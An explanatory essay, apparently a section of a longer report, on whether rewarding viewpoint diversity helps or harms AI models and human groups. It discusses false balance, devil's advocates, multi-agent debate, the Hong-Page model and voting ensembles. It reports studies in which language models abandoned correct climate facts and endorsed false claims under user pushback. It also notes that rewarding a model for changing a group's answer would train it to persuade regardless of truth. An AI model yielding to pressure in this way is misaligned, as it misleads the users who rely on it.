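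None of these parts measures validity. Suppose there are five reference perspectives and the model lists five, four of which match. Its coverage is 0.8 and its uniqueness is 1. If it adds three unsupported perspectives that differ from the rest, coverage and uniqueness stay the same but validity falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The extra perspectives don't lower the model's score, and one might match the remaining reference by luck.

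Before training, a 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen model averaged 16.6 percent on a test of whether answers express the reference perspectives, and 27.2 percent when the request explicitly asked for several perspectives. After training, it averaged 46.7 percent without being asked for several. Fu and colleagues tested the models on more social situations and on OvertonBench's subjective questions, where covering more views is usually desirable.

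### Checking whether a request calls for variety

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) first sorts requests into eight categories according to what should vary between answers.

| Category | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Many correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
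| Random choice | The roll of an imaginary die | The option chosen |
| Problem with one solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method |
| Open problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The method |
| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Creative elements, such as plot or tone |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | The view |

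In their method, a model first assigns the request to a category and then receives an instruction that describes the right kind of variety. For a mathematics problem, the instruction says that there is one correct answer but that each solution should use a different strategy.

The researchers compared the two-step method with general methods that ask for diverse or different responses, using 344 requests, five models and five responses per request. On questions with one correct answer, the general methods and higher temperatures produced about two different answers on average, so at least one was usually wrong. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet consistently gave one answer with the two-step method. On mathematics problems, the general methods did not produce different strategies, while the two-step method produced two or three.

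The extra answers to factual questions show that a method designed to increase variety can do so where variety is harmful. These answers are not necessarily false balance, because a model asked "Can you generate a different answer?" may just guess again.

The categories also seem to match the differences people notice. Eleven people judged whether pairs of responses differed in a meaningful way, without seeing the categories. Their judgments had correlations of at least 0.90 with those of language models that used the categories, compared with about 0.8 for embeddings. The study covered only 105 pairs and left out mathematics.

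Every step after the first depends on classifying the request correctly. The commercial models classified about 85 percent of requests correctly and the open models about 50 percent. If those rates held for settled questions, a commercial model would misclassify about 150 out of every 1,000 and an open model about 500.

Some of those mistakes would do no harm. If a model classified the climate question as a mathematics problem, it would keep the answer fixed and vary the reasoning, which could be useful to a reader. If it classified the question as advice or opinion, the instruction would call for different views, so the method would produce false balance by design. Jain and colleagues warn that the wrong idea of variety could lead a model to misrepresent historical events. Conversely, a model that mistook a story request for a factual question might keep repeating the same plot.

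People also mistake settled facts for matters of opinion. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) divides its test topics into historical, opinion-based and factual ones, and lists the claim that human activity is the primary cause of climate change as opinion-based, alongside abortion and freedom of speech. A developer who used those labels to decide when to reward varied viewpoints would reward a model for disputing a settled fact.

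The encyclopedia category is risky even when the classification is right, because "different factual perspectives" could mean different evidence or different conclusions, and the instruction would have to specify which.

In preliminary training experiments, Jain and colleagues also replaced the diversity measure in DARLING, which multiplies quality by diversity, with judges that used the eight categories. This produced more useful variety than the original DARLING and let the researchers suppress variety on requests that need one answer.

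### False balance in current models

Developers already aim for a kind of balance. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that when Meta released Llama 4, it said it wanted the model to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue". This could encourage false balance, depending on which issues Meta considers contentious.

The most direct test is still *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, in which sceptical users did not push three small open models towards false balance. When the user was strongly sceptical about climate change, Llama used phrases asserting the consensus nearly three times as often. But its rebuttals of vaccine myths weakened under the same pressure. Over five turns of growing scepticism about climate change, its statements of established facts also weakened, although its rebuttals of myths became stronger. The conversations covered only a modest number of claims.

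A larger study suggests that longer arguments are a serious problem. UNESCO and University College London presented *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at the COP31 climate summit in November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback*, the models answered close to 90 percent of climate questions correctly. The researchers then challenged the answers of 15 models. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* reports that every model eventually endorsed false claims and accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under repeated challenges.

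News reports disagree about the study's most quoted figure, eight in ten. Hindustan Times writes that models moved away from correct facts eight times out of ten when users mildly disagreed. IBTimes UK and UA.News' *UNESCO study finds AI vulnerable to climate misinformation* report that when a model switched to a wrong answer, it switched at the first disagreement eight times out of ten. The second reading fits the other numbers better. If models had switched away from 80 percent of their correct answers, accuracy would have fallen by about 72 percentage points, more than twice the reported drop.

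This is a failure to stick to the facts, but it isn't quite false balance. A model that agrees, when challenged, that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change presents only the wrong position. The study also gives a reason not to let a model decide alone which questions are settled. Even the strongest models averaged only 75 percent accuracy when asked whether new evidence supported or contradicted established science, according to TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*.

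Examples that look more like false balance are anecdotal. Haider (2024), in *AI-Powered Web Search Gives Climate Deniers and Conspiracy Theorists Free Rein*, asked Microsoft's Copilot about climate-denial films. Copilot often described them favourably, sometimes noting that views differ. Its answers were better for films that had a Wikipedia page, so the sources it retrieved probably explain much of the problem. These were informal checks of products that have since changed.

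Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* describes a case in which a push for balance may have distorted a chatbot's answers on a settled question. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler noticed that the third version of Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, promoted fringe views in a way that earlier versions had not. When a reporter asked why, Grok replied that xAI had taken steps to make it "politically neutral", which could amplify minority views. But chatbots can't reliably report how their developers trained them, so Grok's explanation is weak evidence.

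### Does training for coverage cause false balance?

No published experiment appears to show that training a model to cover more viewpoints makes it present settled questions as open. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* and the UNESCO study tested pressure from users, not training towards a diversity target, so they don't show that such training would be safe either.

Fu and colleagues' models learn to list several perspectives without being told to, so a model with that habit might also list perspectives when someone asks whether vaccines cause autism, even if its training included only moral dilemmas. But it might learn to do this only for moral dilemmas, or it might answer the vaccine question with several kinds of evidence for the same answer.

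Researchers could find out at modest cost, because the models are small. They could train two copies of a model on the same requests, one with the coverage reward and the other with a reward for quality alone. Before and after training, they would ask both copies the same settled questions in neutral wording and have people sort the answers into categories like those Boykoff and Boykoff used for newspaper articles. If balanced answers became more common only in the copy trained with the coverage reward, that reward would be the likely cause. Repeating the training with settled questions included and a reference set drawn from public opinion would test the more dangerous case, in which the coverage reward directly rewards false answers.

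## Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A discussion can include an opposing view that has no chance of changing anyone's mind. Committees run this risk when they appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against whatever the others favour. The term comes from the Catholic Church, where an official with that title argued against candidates for sainthood.

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people who know only their own side of a question have little reason to believe it. He thought they should hear the objections "from persons who actually believe them", who will defend them as well as they can. In his view, a teacher who describes the objections and then refutes them does not do them justice. Only by hearing from believers will people feel how strong the case against their own view is and find out whether they can answer it.

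Mill accepted a role for devil's advocates when an important truth has no opponents left. He recommended imagining some opponents and giving them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could invent. He also wanted people to understand why a true belief is true, which does not require presenting the two sides as equally well supported.

### George Ball and the Vietnam War

A sincere dissenter can become a token one if colleagues learn to discount what he says. James Thomson (1968) described this process in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* He saw it happen while working on East Asia at the State Department and the White House between 1961 and 1966, as the United States expanded its role in the Vietnam War.

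His main example was George Ball, the under secretary of state. Ball's doubts were sincere. American Diplomacy's *Going to War in Vietnam* (2007) recounts that Ball warned President Kennedy that the country would have 300,000 men in Vietnam within five years. Kennedy told him he was "crazier than Hell". American troop numbers passed 300,000 in 1966.

Under President Johnson, Ball's colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. According to Thomson, they asked him from time to time to state his case. Ball presumably felt that he had fought for what was right, and the others felt that they had given his side a full hearing. The war kept growing. Thomson called this "the domestication of dissenters". He reported that Johnson would greet another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson also admitted that he had enjoyed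 it when his own superior called him a "favorite dove".

A label like this makes an objection predictable and therefore easy to discount. Ball's colleagues could treat his warning about the war as part of his job. The label may also have made the opposition look smaller than it was. Ball seemed to be alone at the time, but Thomas Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau during those years, wrote in *A Retrospective Preface Thirty-five Years Later* that later memoirs showed many prominent officials had been hawks in public and doves in private. Thomson suggested that officials stayed silent partly because they expected to lose and wanted to keep their influence over later decisions.

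Thomson was a critic of the war describing former colleagues, and he could not know what would have happened without Ball. He conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet. Psychologists can test the effect of dissent by running many similar discussions and changing only the dissenter.

### Sincere and assigned dissent in experiments

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has spent much of her career on this comparison. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her designs. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and read arguments that the researchers had written in advance and attributed to three other people. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some sessions the third agreed too, and in others the third argued for a high award, either as a sincere opinion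 or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were the same either way. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted these thoughts and noted which were original and which repeated what others had said.

Mill expected believers to argue better than people playing a role. This design tests a possibility he did not consider, that a sincere dissenter has more effect even when the arguments are word for word the same. If that happens, the quality of the arguments cannot be the reason.

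Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison the devil's advocate mostly prompted people to find more support for the view they already held. Their new experiment measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. A sincere minority did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate tested: one whose real opinion matched the assigned position, one whose real opinion differed from it, and one whose real opinion was unknown.

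The first kind of devil's advocate believed what they were saying, and the others knew it, but the assigned role apparently still weakened the effect. Ball was in much the same position. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you cannot really argue with someone who is pretending, and that a sincere challenge can free other people to speak even when the challenger is wrong.

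More and better solutions do not necessarily lead to a better decision, and students in a laboratory may not behave like a company's managers. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations, in 67 groups of three. The researchers first asked everyone which option they preferred, then formed some groups whose members all agreed and others that were split two to one. Some groups of each type used a devil's advocate.

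The experiment measured whether groups looked mainly for information that supported the option they already favoured. Real differences of opinion reduced this bias more than the devil's advocate did. Confidence helped explain the result, presumably because three people who already agree feel little need to question their choice and know that an appointed critic doesn't believe the objections they are raising.

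*Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, a later study by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, measured whether groups reached the right answer. It gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision with four candidates. The task was a hidden profile, meaning that each member had only some of the information and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining it. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began with different preferences did so more often, even when none of those preferences was right. Disagreement can therefore help a group even if no member knows the answer at the start, as long as it makes them share and compare what they know.

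### When an assigned critic helps

An assigned critic can still be useful. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments as showing that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, write that devil's advocacy also improved groups' performance in past research, compared with simply following an expert's recommendation. Dialectical inquiry, a related technique that sets a plan against a counterplan, did so too.

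These findings are compatible with Nemeth's because the comparisons differ. Schwenk compared a devil's advocate with no devil's advocate, while Nemeth compared one with a sincere dissenter. A devil's advocate can therefore be better than none but worse than a sincere dissenter. Schwenk's comparison is the relevant one for a group whose members already agree, because it has no sincere dissenter to call on.

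A critic who points out an arithmetic error in a sales forecast can improve the decision even if they don't care about it, because anyone can check the sum. Sincerity should matter more when the group must look for new options or reconsider how it sees the problem, which is closer to what Nemeth measured.

In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out. According to the study, the benefit may also shrink when the information that points to the right answer is harder to uncover.

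### Language models in human groups

A chatbot seems well suited to playing devil's advocate, since it has no career or social standing to lose. But in a 2024 Johns Hopkins University study with 272 participants, an early chatbot built to disagree with its users did not shift their opinions. Models have improved a great deal since then, and researchers have begun placing them in group discussions.

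Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited 96 people in South Korea for *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* and divided them into 24 groups of four. In each group, three people played senior employees and one played a junior. Their instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior to prefer a bold one. The seniors would also decide whether the junior received a bonus. Each group made one decision without a chatbot and one with a chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-4o and posted a gentle counterargument after every eight messages.

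Across the experiment, about 80 percent of final decisions matched what the seniors wanted, and the counterarguments had little effect on them. But juniors rated their overall experience higher with the chatbot (4.92 out of 7) than without it (3.79). One said it helped not to be the only person with a different opinion. Thomson had described something similar at the White House, where everyone felt better about the process but the policy stayed the same.

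In half of the groups, the junior could also send objections privately to the chatbot, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Lee and colleagues expected this to protect juniors, but the juniors' average rating fell to 2.92, and they felt less safe speaking up than they did without a chatbot. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The junior's objections were sincere, but they reached the seniors as routine output from a chatbot set up to disagree. Only about a dozen juniors used each version, so the exact ratings are uncertain. Neither option was correct, so the experiment cannot show whether ignoring the chatbot led to worse decisions.

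Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a hidden profile about hiring a professor, a task with a correct answer. They divided the groups equally between no chatbot, a chatbot that messaged the whole group, and one that messaged each member privately. Each time someone wrote a message, GPT-5 scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or play devil's advocate. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, it wrote that kind of message. The devil's advocate score rose when members agreed quickly without considering alternatives. The model did not know the candidates' qualities, so it could not supply the answer.

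Of the 46 groups without a chatbot, 15 (33 percent) unanimously chose the best candidate. In each of the other two conditions, 26 of 46 groups (57 percent) did so. It is hard to say how much of this large improvement came from dissent, because the groups with a chatbot received summaries and encouragement along with the counterarguments. Groups with a chatbot also sent almost 60 percent more messages agreeing on a choice. Since a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, some of the gain may have come from helping members who were already leaning towards that candidate to agree.

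In an earlier experiment, reported in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay (2025) studied 281 groups that had to choose a city for a sporting event. A GPT-4o facilitator got the groups to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly changed the final decisions. The GPT-4o facilitator did not play devil's advocate, but that may not explain why the results were less encouraging than those of Córdova and colleagues, because the task and the model also differed. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the newer experiment without the counterarguments.

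### Assigned opponents in debates between models

Developers also have several language models discuss a question before answering, hoping they will correct each other. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) tested whether the models' disagreements in such debates affect their answers. Models answered 50 multiple-choice opinion questions from international surveys, then replied to each other in pairs or threes. After each reply, a model reported how much it agreed with the other model's message and gave its current answer to the original question.

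Instructions easily changed the tone of the debate. Models told to seek common ground reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 percent of replies, depending on the models and the size of the group. Models told to challenge each position reported it in 10 to 19 percent. But over a whole debate, models kept their initial answer more than 90 percent of the time.

Qian then took recorded debates between pairs of different models, went back to a chosen turn, and privately told one model to oppose the central conclusion of the message it was answering. The table compares 300 such cases with how the same debates had continued without the instruction.

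| | Ordinary debate | Assigned opponent |
|---|---|---|
| First model strongly agrees with the message | 52.3% | 0% |
| Second model replies with partial disagreement | 25.7% | 76.0% |
| Second model changes its answer | 6.4% | 7.7% |

*Figures from Qian.*

The assigned opponent tripled the rate of disagreement in the reply, yet it changed only about four more answers in 300 cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One model, Alibaba's Qwen, did rate its own earlier reasoning lower after reading the assigned opponent's argument (5.54 out of 7) than after reading the ordinary one (6.26). The questions had no correct answers, so the results do not show whether the models should have changed their answers more often.

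We also cannot tell whether the assigned opponents would have stood by their objections, because each of these debates ended with the second model's reply. In the ordinary debates between different models, disagreement often lasted longer than one message. Qian sampled 176 turns in which a model had just received partial disagreement and responded in one of the three usual ways. The model disagreed in return in 116 turns, partly agreed in 40 and strongly agreed in 20. In 11 of those last 20, it also changed its answer. Some of the models had instructions to be hostile, though, so they may have kept disagreeing more because of the instructions than because of their positions.

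When questions have correct answers, researchers can check whether a changed answer is an improvement. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer difficult multiple-choice questions and looked at those on which the copies disagreed. In 37 percent of cases, a copy changed its answer when it reconsidered the question without any information from the others. A researcher who overlooked this would credit the debate with changes that would have happened anyway.

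Among the copies that kept their answers when reconsidering alone, 29 percent adopted another copy's answer once they saw it. When one of the other copies had the right answer, switching did more good than harm. Reading the others' full reasoning also made individual copies more accurate, but a majority vote among them was no more accurate than a vote after each had reconsidered alone. The exchange also used 57 percent more text. Hao and colleagues tried making the copies less willing to adopt each other's answers, which blocked both good and bad changes and did not detectably improve accuracy. A model that never changes its answer can therefore preserve disagreement without helping the group.

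Assigned criticism has worked better on some other tasks. *DEBATE* (2024) used language models to grade text and told one of them to criticise the others' assessments. This method beat the best earlier ones on two standard tests of automatic grading. Qian also cites a 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton, in which models debated an article that the judge could not read. The debate helped the judge answer questions about it, but results were mixed on tasks where the debaters knew nothing the judge didn't.

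In Kenton's study, the opponents' arguments could contain information that was new to the judge. Two models given the same question and trained on much the same text have little new information to exchange, whatever their instructions. Qian suggests giving debaters different information or tools, but has not tested this directly.

### A test for token dissent

Counting positions cannot identify token dissent, because richness gives full credit to any position that appears at all. It is better to check whether the dissent could have made a difference. Removing the dissenter and seeing whether the result changes is not enough to test this, as an example shows.

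Suppose a committee must choose between two suppliers, A and B. Its members think the odds are 4 to 1 that A is better, and they will choose whichever supplier seems more likely to be better. A dissenter who prefers B presents evidence with a strength of *L*, which means that the committee would be *L* times as likely to see this evidence if B were better than if A were. Members who take the evidence at face value divide their odds by *L*. Members who discount it because of who presents it divide by a smaller number, *L* raised to a power *w* between 0 and 1:

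odds in favour of A = 4 / *L*^*w*

| | Weak evidence (*L* = 2) | Strong evidence (*L* = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| No dissenter | 4 to 1, choose A | 4 to 1, choose A |
| Dissenter with full weight (*w* = 1) | 2 to 1, choose A | 1 to 4, choose B |
| Dissenter with a quarter of the weight (*w* = 0.25) | 3.4 to 1, choose A | 2 to 1, choose A |

*Own arithmetic from invented figures.*

With weak evidence, the committee chooses A in every row, so removing the dissenter would not change the decision, even where the members listened fairly. With strong evidence, only the fair committee changes its decision. The committee that discounts the dissenter would need evidence stronger than 256 to change its decision, and if *w* were zero, no evidence would be enough.

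The test therefore has two parts. The first is to run the discussion several times with the dissenter and several times without, since Hao and colleagues' results show how often answers change on their own. If the dissenter makes no difference, the second is to give the dissenter evidence strong enough to change a fair group's decision and run the discussion again. If the decision still never changes, the dissent is token. Giving the same evidence to an ordinary member would show whether the dissenter's role is the obstacle.

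Qian's experiment with assigned opponents resembles the first part, except that it replaced an ordinary reply instead of removing it. It did not include the second part, because the opponents received an instruction but no new evidence. So we know that the opponents seldom changed an answer, but not whether a good reason would have.

### When a dissenter should fail

A sincere dissenter may fail to persuade a group because the group listened and correctly judged the case weak. The first column of the table gives an example. The committee's choice of A does not show that the dissenter was a token.

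The second part of the test is hardest to apply to settled questions. There is no strong evidence that vaccines cause autism, so a tester would have to invent some. A model that changed its answer after reading invented studies might be open to evidence or just gullible. In the UNESCO study of climate questions, every model eventually endorsed false claims under repeated challenge, and a test that looked only for changed answers would have counted this as a success. Testers should therefore also try confident arguments that contain no evidence, which should not change the model's answer. Questions about an imaginary drug or company would let them vary the evidence without spreading false claims about a real one.

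The tester also has to decide what counts as a change in the result. A dissenter may lose the vote but persuade the group to add a safeguard, start with a small trial or review the decision in six months. If Ball slowed the growth of the war, as Thomson thought possible, a test that recorded only whether the government escalated would have missed his effect. The test also cannot detect sincerity. A hired critic who changes the decision would pass, even if Nemeth's results suggest that a sincere dissenter would have prompted more thought.

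Real committees cannot repeat a meeting without one of their members, but they can record what happens to objections. If a devil's advocate has spoken at forty meetings and no plan has changed, either the plans were all very good or the members have stopped listening. An outsider could review a few rejected objections to find out which.

With language models, the discussion is easy to repeat, so a developer might use the test in training and reward a dissenting model whenever it changes the group's answer. This would teach the model to be persuasive whether or not it was right. On a settled question, where the group starts with the correct answer, the model could earn the reward only by talking the others out of it.

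## The dispute over whether diversity or randomness helps groups solve problems

The best-known theoretical argument for diverse groups comes from a computer model that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. People often summarise it as "diversity trumps ability". Landemore and Sakai describe in *Revisiting Plato's Cave* how political theorists have used it to defend democratic deliberation. A brief to the US Supreme Court also cited it in support of diversity in the armed forces.

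Critics reply that the model shows a benefit of randomness. If randomness were enough to make a group better at solving problems, a diversity score that rewards noise might be useful.

### A search around a ring

Hong and Page (2004) set out the model in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. The problem has 2,000 possible solutions arranged in a ring. A computer gives each one a random value between 0 and 100, and the aim is to find a solution with a high value. Each "agent" is a search rule made of three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11. An agent with those steps checks the solution 1 place ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then tries 4 places ahead, then 11, then 1 again, and stops when none of its steps leads to a higher value.

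The agents in a team search in turn. When the first agent gets stuck, the second starts from that point, and the search goes round the team until it reaches a solution that no member can improve.

A ring of ten solutions is small enough to search by hand.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 31 | 58 | 12 | 74 | 45 | 90 | 27 | 66 | 83 | 50 |

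Suppose an agent with two step sizes, 1 and 3, starts at position 1, where the value is 31. The value one place ahead is 58, which is higher than 31, so the agent moves to position 2. From there, the value three places ahead is 45 and the value one place ahead is 12. Both are lower than 58, so the agent stops.

A partner with step sizes 2 and 5 takes over. It finds 74 two places ahead and moves to position 4, then finds 83 five places further on and moves to position 9. Its next steps wrap round the ring to 31 and 74, which are both lower. The first agent tries again and finds only 50 and 58, so the team finishes at 83 and misses the 90 seven places ahead. A partner with step sizes 3 and 1 would have left the team at 58, because it would have checked the same two places as the first agent.

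With step sizes from 1 to 12, there are 1,320 possible agents. Hong and Page scored each one by the average value it reached across all starting points. They then compared a team of the highest scorers with a team picked at random and averaged the results over 50 trials.

| | Best agents | Random agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| Twenty agents, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
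| Ten agents, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

*Average value reached by the team, from Hong and Page.*

The random teams won each comparison, although their members were only slightly worse individually. In one run that Hong and Page describe in detail, the best of all the agents scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. Because the best agents resembled each other, they tended to get stuck in the same places.

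### The theorem and Thompson's objection

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the result. It assumes that:

- An agent never moves to a worse solution, and restarting it where it stopped changes nothing.
- No agent finds the best solution from every starting point.
- At every solution except the best one, at least one agent can move on.
- One agent has a higher average score than all the others.

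Agents are drawn at random from this collection, with repeats allowed. According to the theorem, for some team size and some larger pool size, a randomly drawn team will beat a team of the same size consisting of the best agents in the pool.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) argued that this is close to trivial. She imagined six agents, one for each face of a die. If we roll the die 50 times to choose a team, it will almost certainly include all six agents. That team always finds the best solution, because at least one member can improve on any other solution. For the second team, we roll 10,000 times and keep the 50 best agents. The top agent will come up more than 1,600 times, so all 50 places go to copies of it, and the team gets stuck wherever a single copy would.

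The theorem therefore compares a team of all the agents, including the best one, with the best agent alone. Thompson pointed out that an employer cannot hire fifty copies of one applicant, so the theorem is irrelevant to hiring. Hong and Page had acknowledged that the identical copies were a side effect of proving a simplified version, and wrote that in the general version the best agents are only similar.

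Thompson also found a gap in the proof. If two solutions have the same value, agents can pass the search back and forth between them without improving. Assuming no ties fixes this. The simulation also doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, which is a more serious problem for the theorem as an explanation. An agent at the second-highest value can improve only by reaching the highest. With 2,000 solutions and steps of up to 20, the highest has only about a 1 percent chance of being close enough, and otherwise every agent is stuck.

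Daniel Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, rejected Thompson's mathematical criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem is valid. The theorem is valid once ties are excluded, and the shortness of its proof does not change that. But Page had called the result "a mathematical truth", and *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) objects that the mathematics guarantees the conclusion only if the assumptions hold. The third assumption is that someone can always improve on a solution that is not the best, and whether this holds is most of what we would want to know about a real team. Thompson has the stronger argument on this point, so the case for diversity has to rest on the simulation.

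### Randomness or coverage?

Thompson attributed the simulation's result to randomness rather than diversity. Computer scientists have known for decades that random choices can improve an algorithm, and the winning teams were chosen at random. If diversity were the cause, she reasoned, the most diverse teams possible should do even better. She built several teams of ten with the maximum score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, and all of them did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

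This is a good test of the measure, but the measure is flawed because it counts a change of order as a difference in method. It compares two agents' step sizes position by position. Hong and Page give the example of (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6), which differ in every position and so have the maximum diversity of 1. Yet these agents get stuck at the same solutions, since both stop when nothing 5, 6 or 9 places ahead is better. Thompson joked that one could call the same number "hostility" and conclude that teams should hire people who dislike each other.

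The philosopher Daniel Singer replied to Thompson in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). He defends diversity as the explanation and argues that the failure of Thompson's argument shows why we need to be clearer about how we measure diversity. According to a paper he wrote with Patrick Grim and others, Singer found that diverse teams are indisputably stronger than random ones on some measures.

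*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) measures diversity by coverage, meaning how many of the available step sizes a team has among its members. According to the paper's online supplement, the researchers built high-coverage teams by choosing the first agent at random, then choosing each later one to repeat as few step sizes as possible. These teams beat random teams in every setting shown.

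Coverage also explains why the best agents did badly together. In one of Grim and colleagues' runs, the nine best agents used only five of the twelve step sizes (2, 4, 5, 6 and 12), while nine random agents would use about eleven on average. Thompson's result may have a similar cause. With step sizes up to 20, ten agents can get the maximum score on Hong and Page's diversity measure by using the same ten step sizes in different orders. Ten random agents use about sixteen. Thompson does not list the step sizes in her teams, so we can't be sure this happened.

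She did show that Hong and Page's measure fails to explain their result. Singer, along with Grim and colleagues, showed that a better measure can explain it, and that a team designed to cover a range of methods does better than one picked at random. Random selection worked because it was an easy way to get that coverage. It may also be the best way available outside the model, because nobody has a complete list of the methods that might solve a real problem, so nobody can design a team to cover them.

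### When expertise wins

Grim and colleagues also repeated the original simulation with teams of nine on 1,000 different rings. The random team beat the team of best agents on 97.6 percent of them, with an average of 94.82 against 92.53, so the finding itself is solid. But Grim and colleagues question whether the best agents should be called experts, because an agent that does well on a ring of random values has step sizes that happen to suit that ring. For example, the step sizes 4 and 12 appeared in all nine of the best agents on one ring and in none of the best agents on the next two.

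A real expert should also do well on the next problem of the same kind. To allow for this, the researchers made smoother rings by setting random values only at certain points and joining them with straight lines, so that neighbouring solutions had similar values. An agent's success on one ring then predicted its success on another. A step size of 1 was nearly always useful because it climbs a slope without overshooting the top, and a step size of 12 became useful because it can jump across a valley.

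Once the random points were more than about four places apart on average, the team of best agents won. Its lead was small. In one setting it scored 0.760 and the random team scored 0.756, out of a maximum of 1. Random teams regained the lead when agents could draw on a wider range of step sizes, up to 24 in one example. They also did better when all the members searched at once and continued from the best solution anyone had found. Under this method, teams that mixed the best agents with random ones beat teams of only one kind, and three or four of the best agents in a team of nine was about right.

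So the model doesn't show that either diversity or expertise is generally better. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson concludes from it only that choosing the best individuals doesn't automatically produce the best team. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates the models and concludes, more sceptically, that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

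### Good and bad diversity in a vote

Every agent on the ring can see which of two solutions has the higher value, so the team ignores a useless suggestion and loses only a little time. A group voting on a yes/no question lacks this protection, because a wrong vote counts as much as a right one. In *Diversity and ability*, Duijf notes that researchers had not systematically studied the trade-off between diversity and expertise in small groups that deliberate on such questions.

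Machine learning offers a simpler version of the problem. Developers often train several programs to classify something, such as whether an email is spam, and go with the majority. Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *"Good" and "Bad" Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, worked out exactly how disagreement affects the result:

majority's error = average individual error − good diversity + bad diversity

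Good diversity is the average share of votes cast against a correct majority, counting questions where the majority is wrong as zero. These votes are mistakes, but the group outvotes them. Bad diversity is the corresponding average for votes cast against a wrong majority, which are correct but outvoted.

If three voters are each right 70 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, all three are right 34.3 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and exactly two are right 44.1 percent of the time (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3). The majority is therefore right 78.4 percent of the time. If the three always made the same mistakes, the majority would be right only 70 percent of the time, so independent mistakes raise its accuracy by 8.4 percentage points.

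Now add two people who answer by flipping a coin. The majority of five is right in three situations:

- All three original voters are right (34.3 percent), whatever the coins do.
- Two are right and at least one coin is too (44.1 × 0.75 = 33.1 percent).
- One is right and so are both coins (18.9 × 0.25 = 4.7 percent).

The total is 72.1 percent, barely better than one of the original voters alone. The table also shows the result if the two new voters had been as good as the first three. Pairwise disagreement is the probability that two voters give different answers, averaged over all pairs.

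| | Three voters | Plus two coin-flippers | Plus two voters right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 78.4% | 72.1% | 83.7% |
| Pairwise disagreement | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Average individual error | 0.300 | 0.380 | 0.300 |
| Good diversity | 0.147 | 0.198 | 0.196 |
| Bad diversity | 0.063 | 0.097 | 0.059 |

*Own arithmetic, using Brown and Kuncheva's formula for the last three rows.*

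A developer who rewarded disagreement would choose the coin-flippers, who make the vote worse, over the two competent voters, who improve it but leave the disagreement score unchanged. Rewarding only good diversity would not help, because the coin-flippers score slightly higher on that too. Good diversity minus bad diversity also rises when they join, from 0.084 to 0.101, but this gain offsets only a small part of the 0.08 they add to the average individual error.

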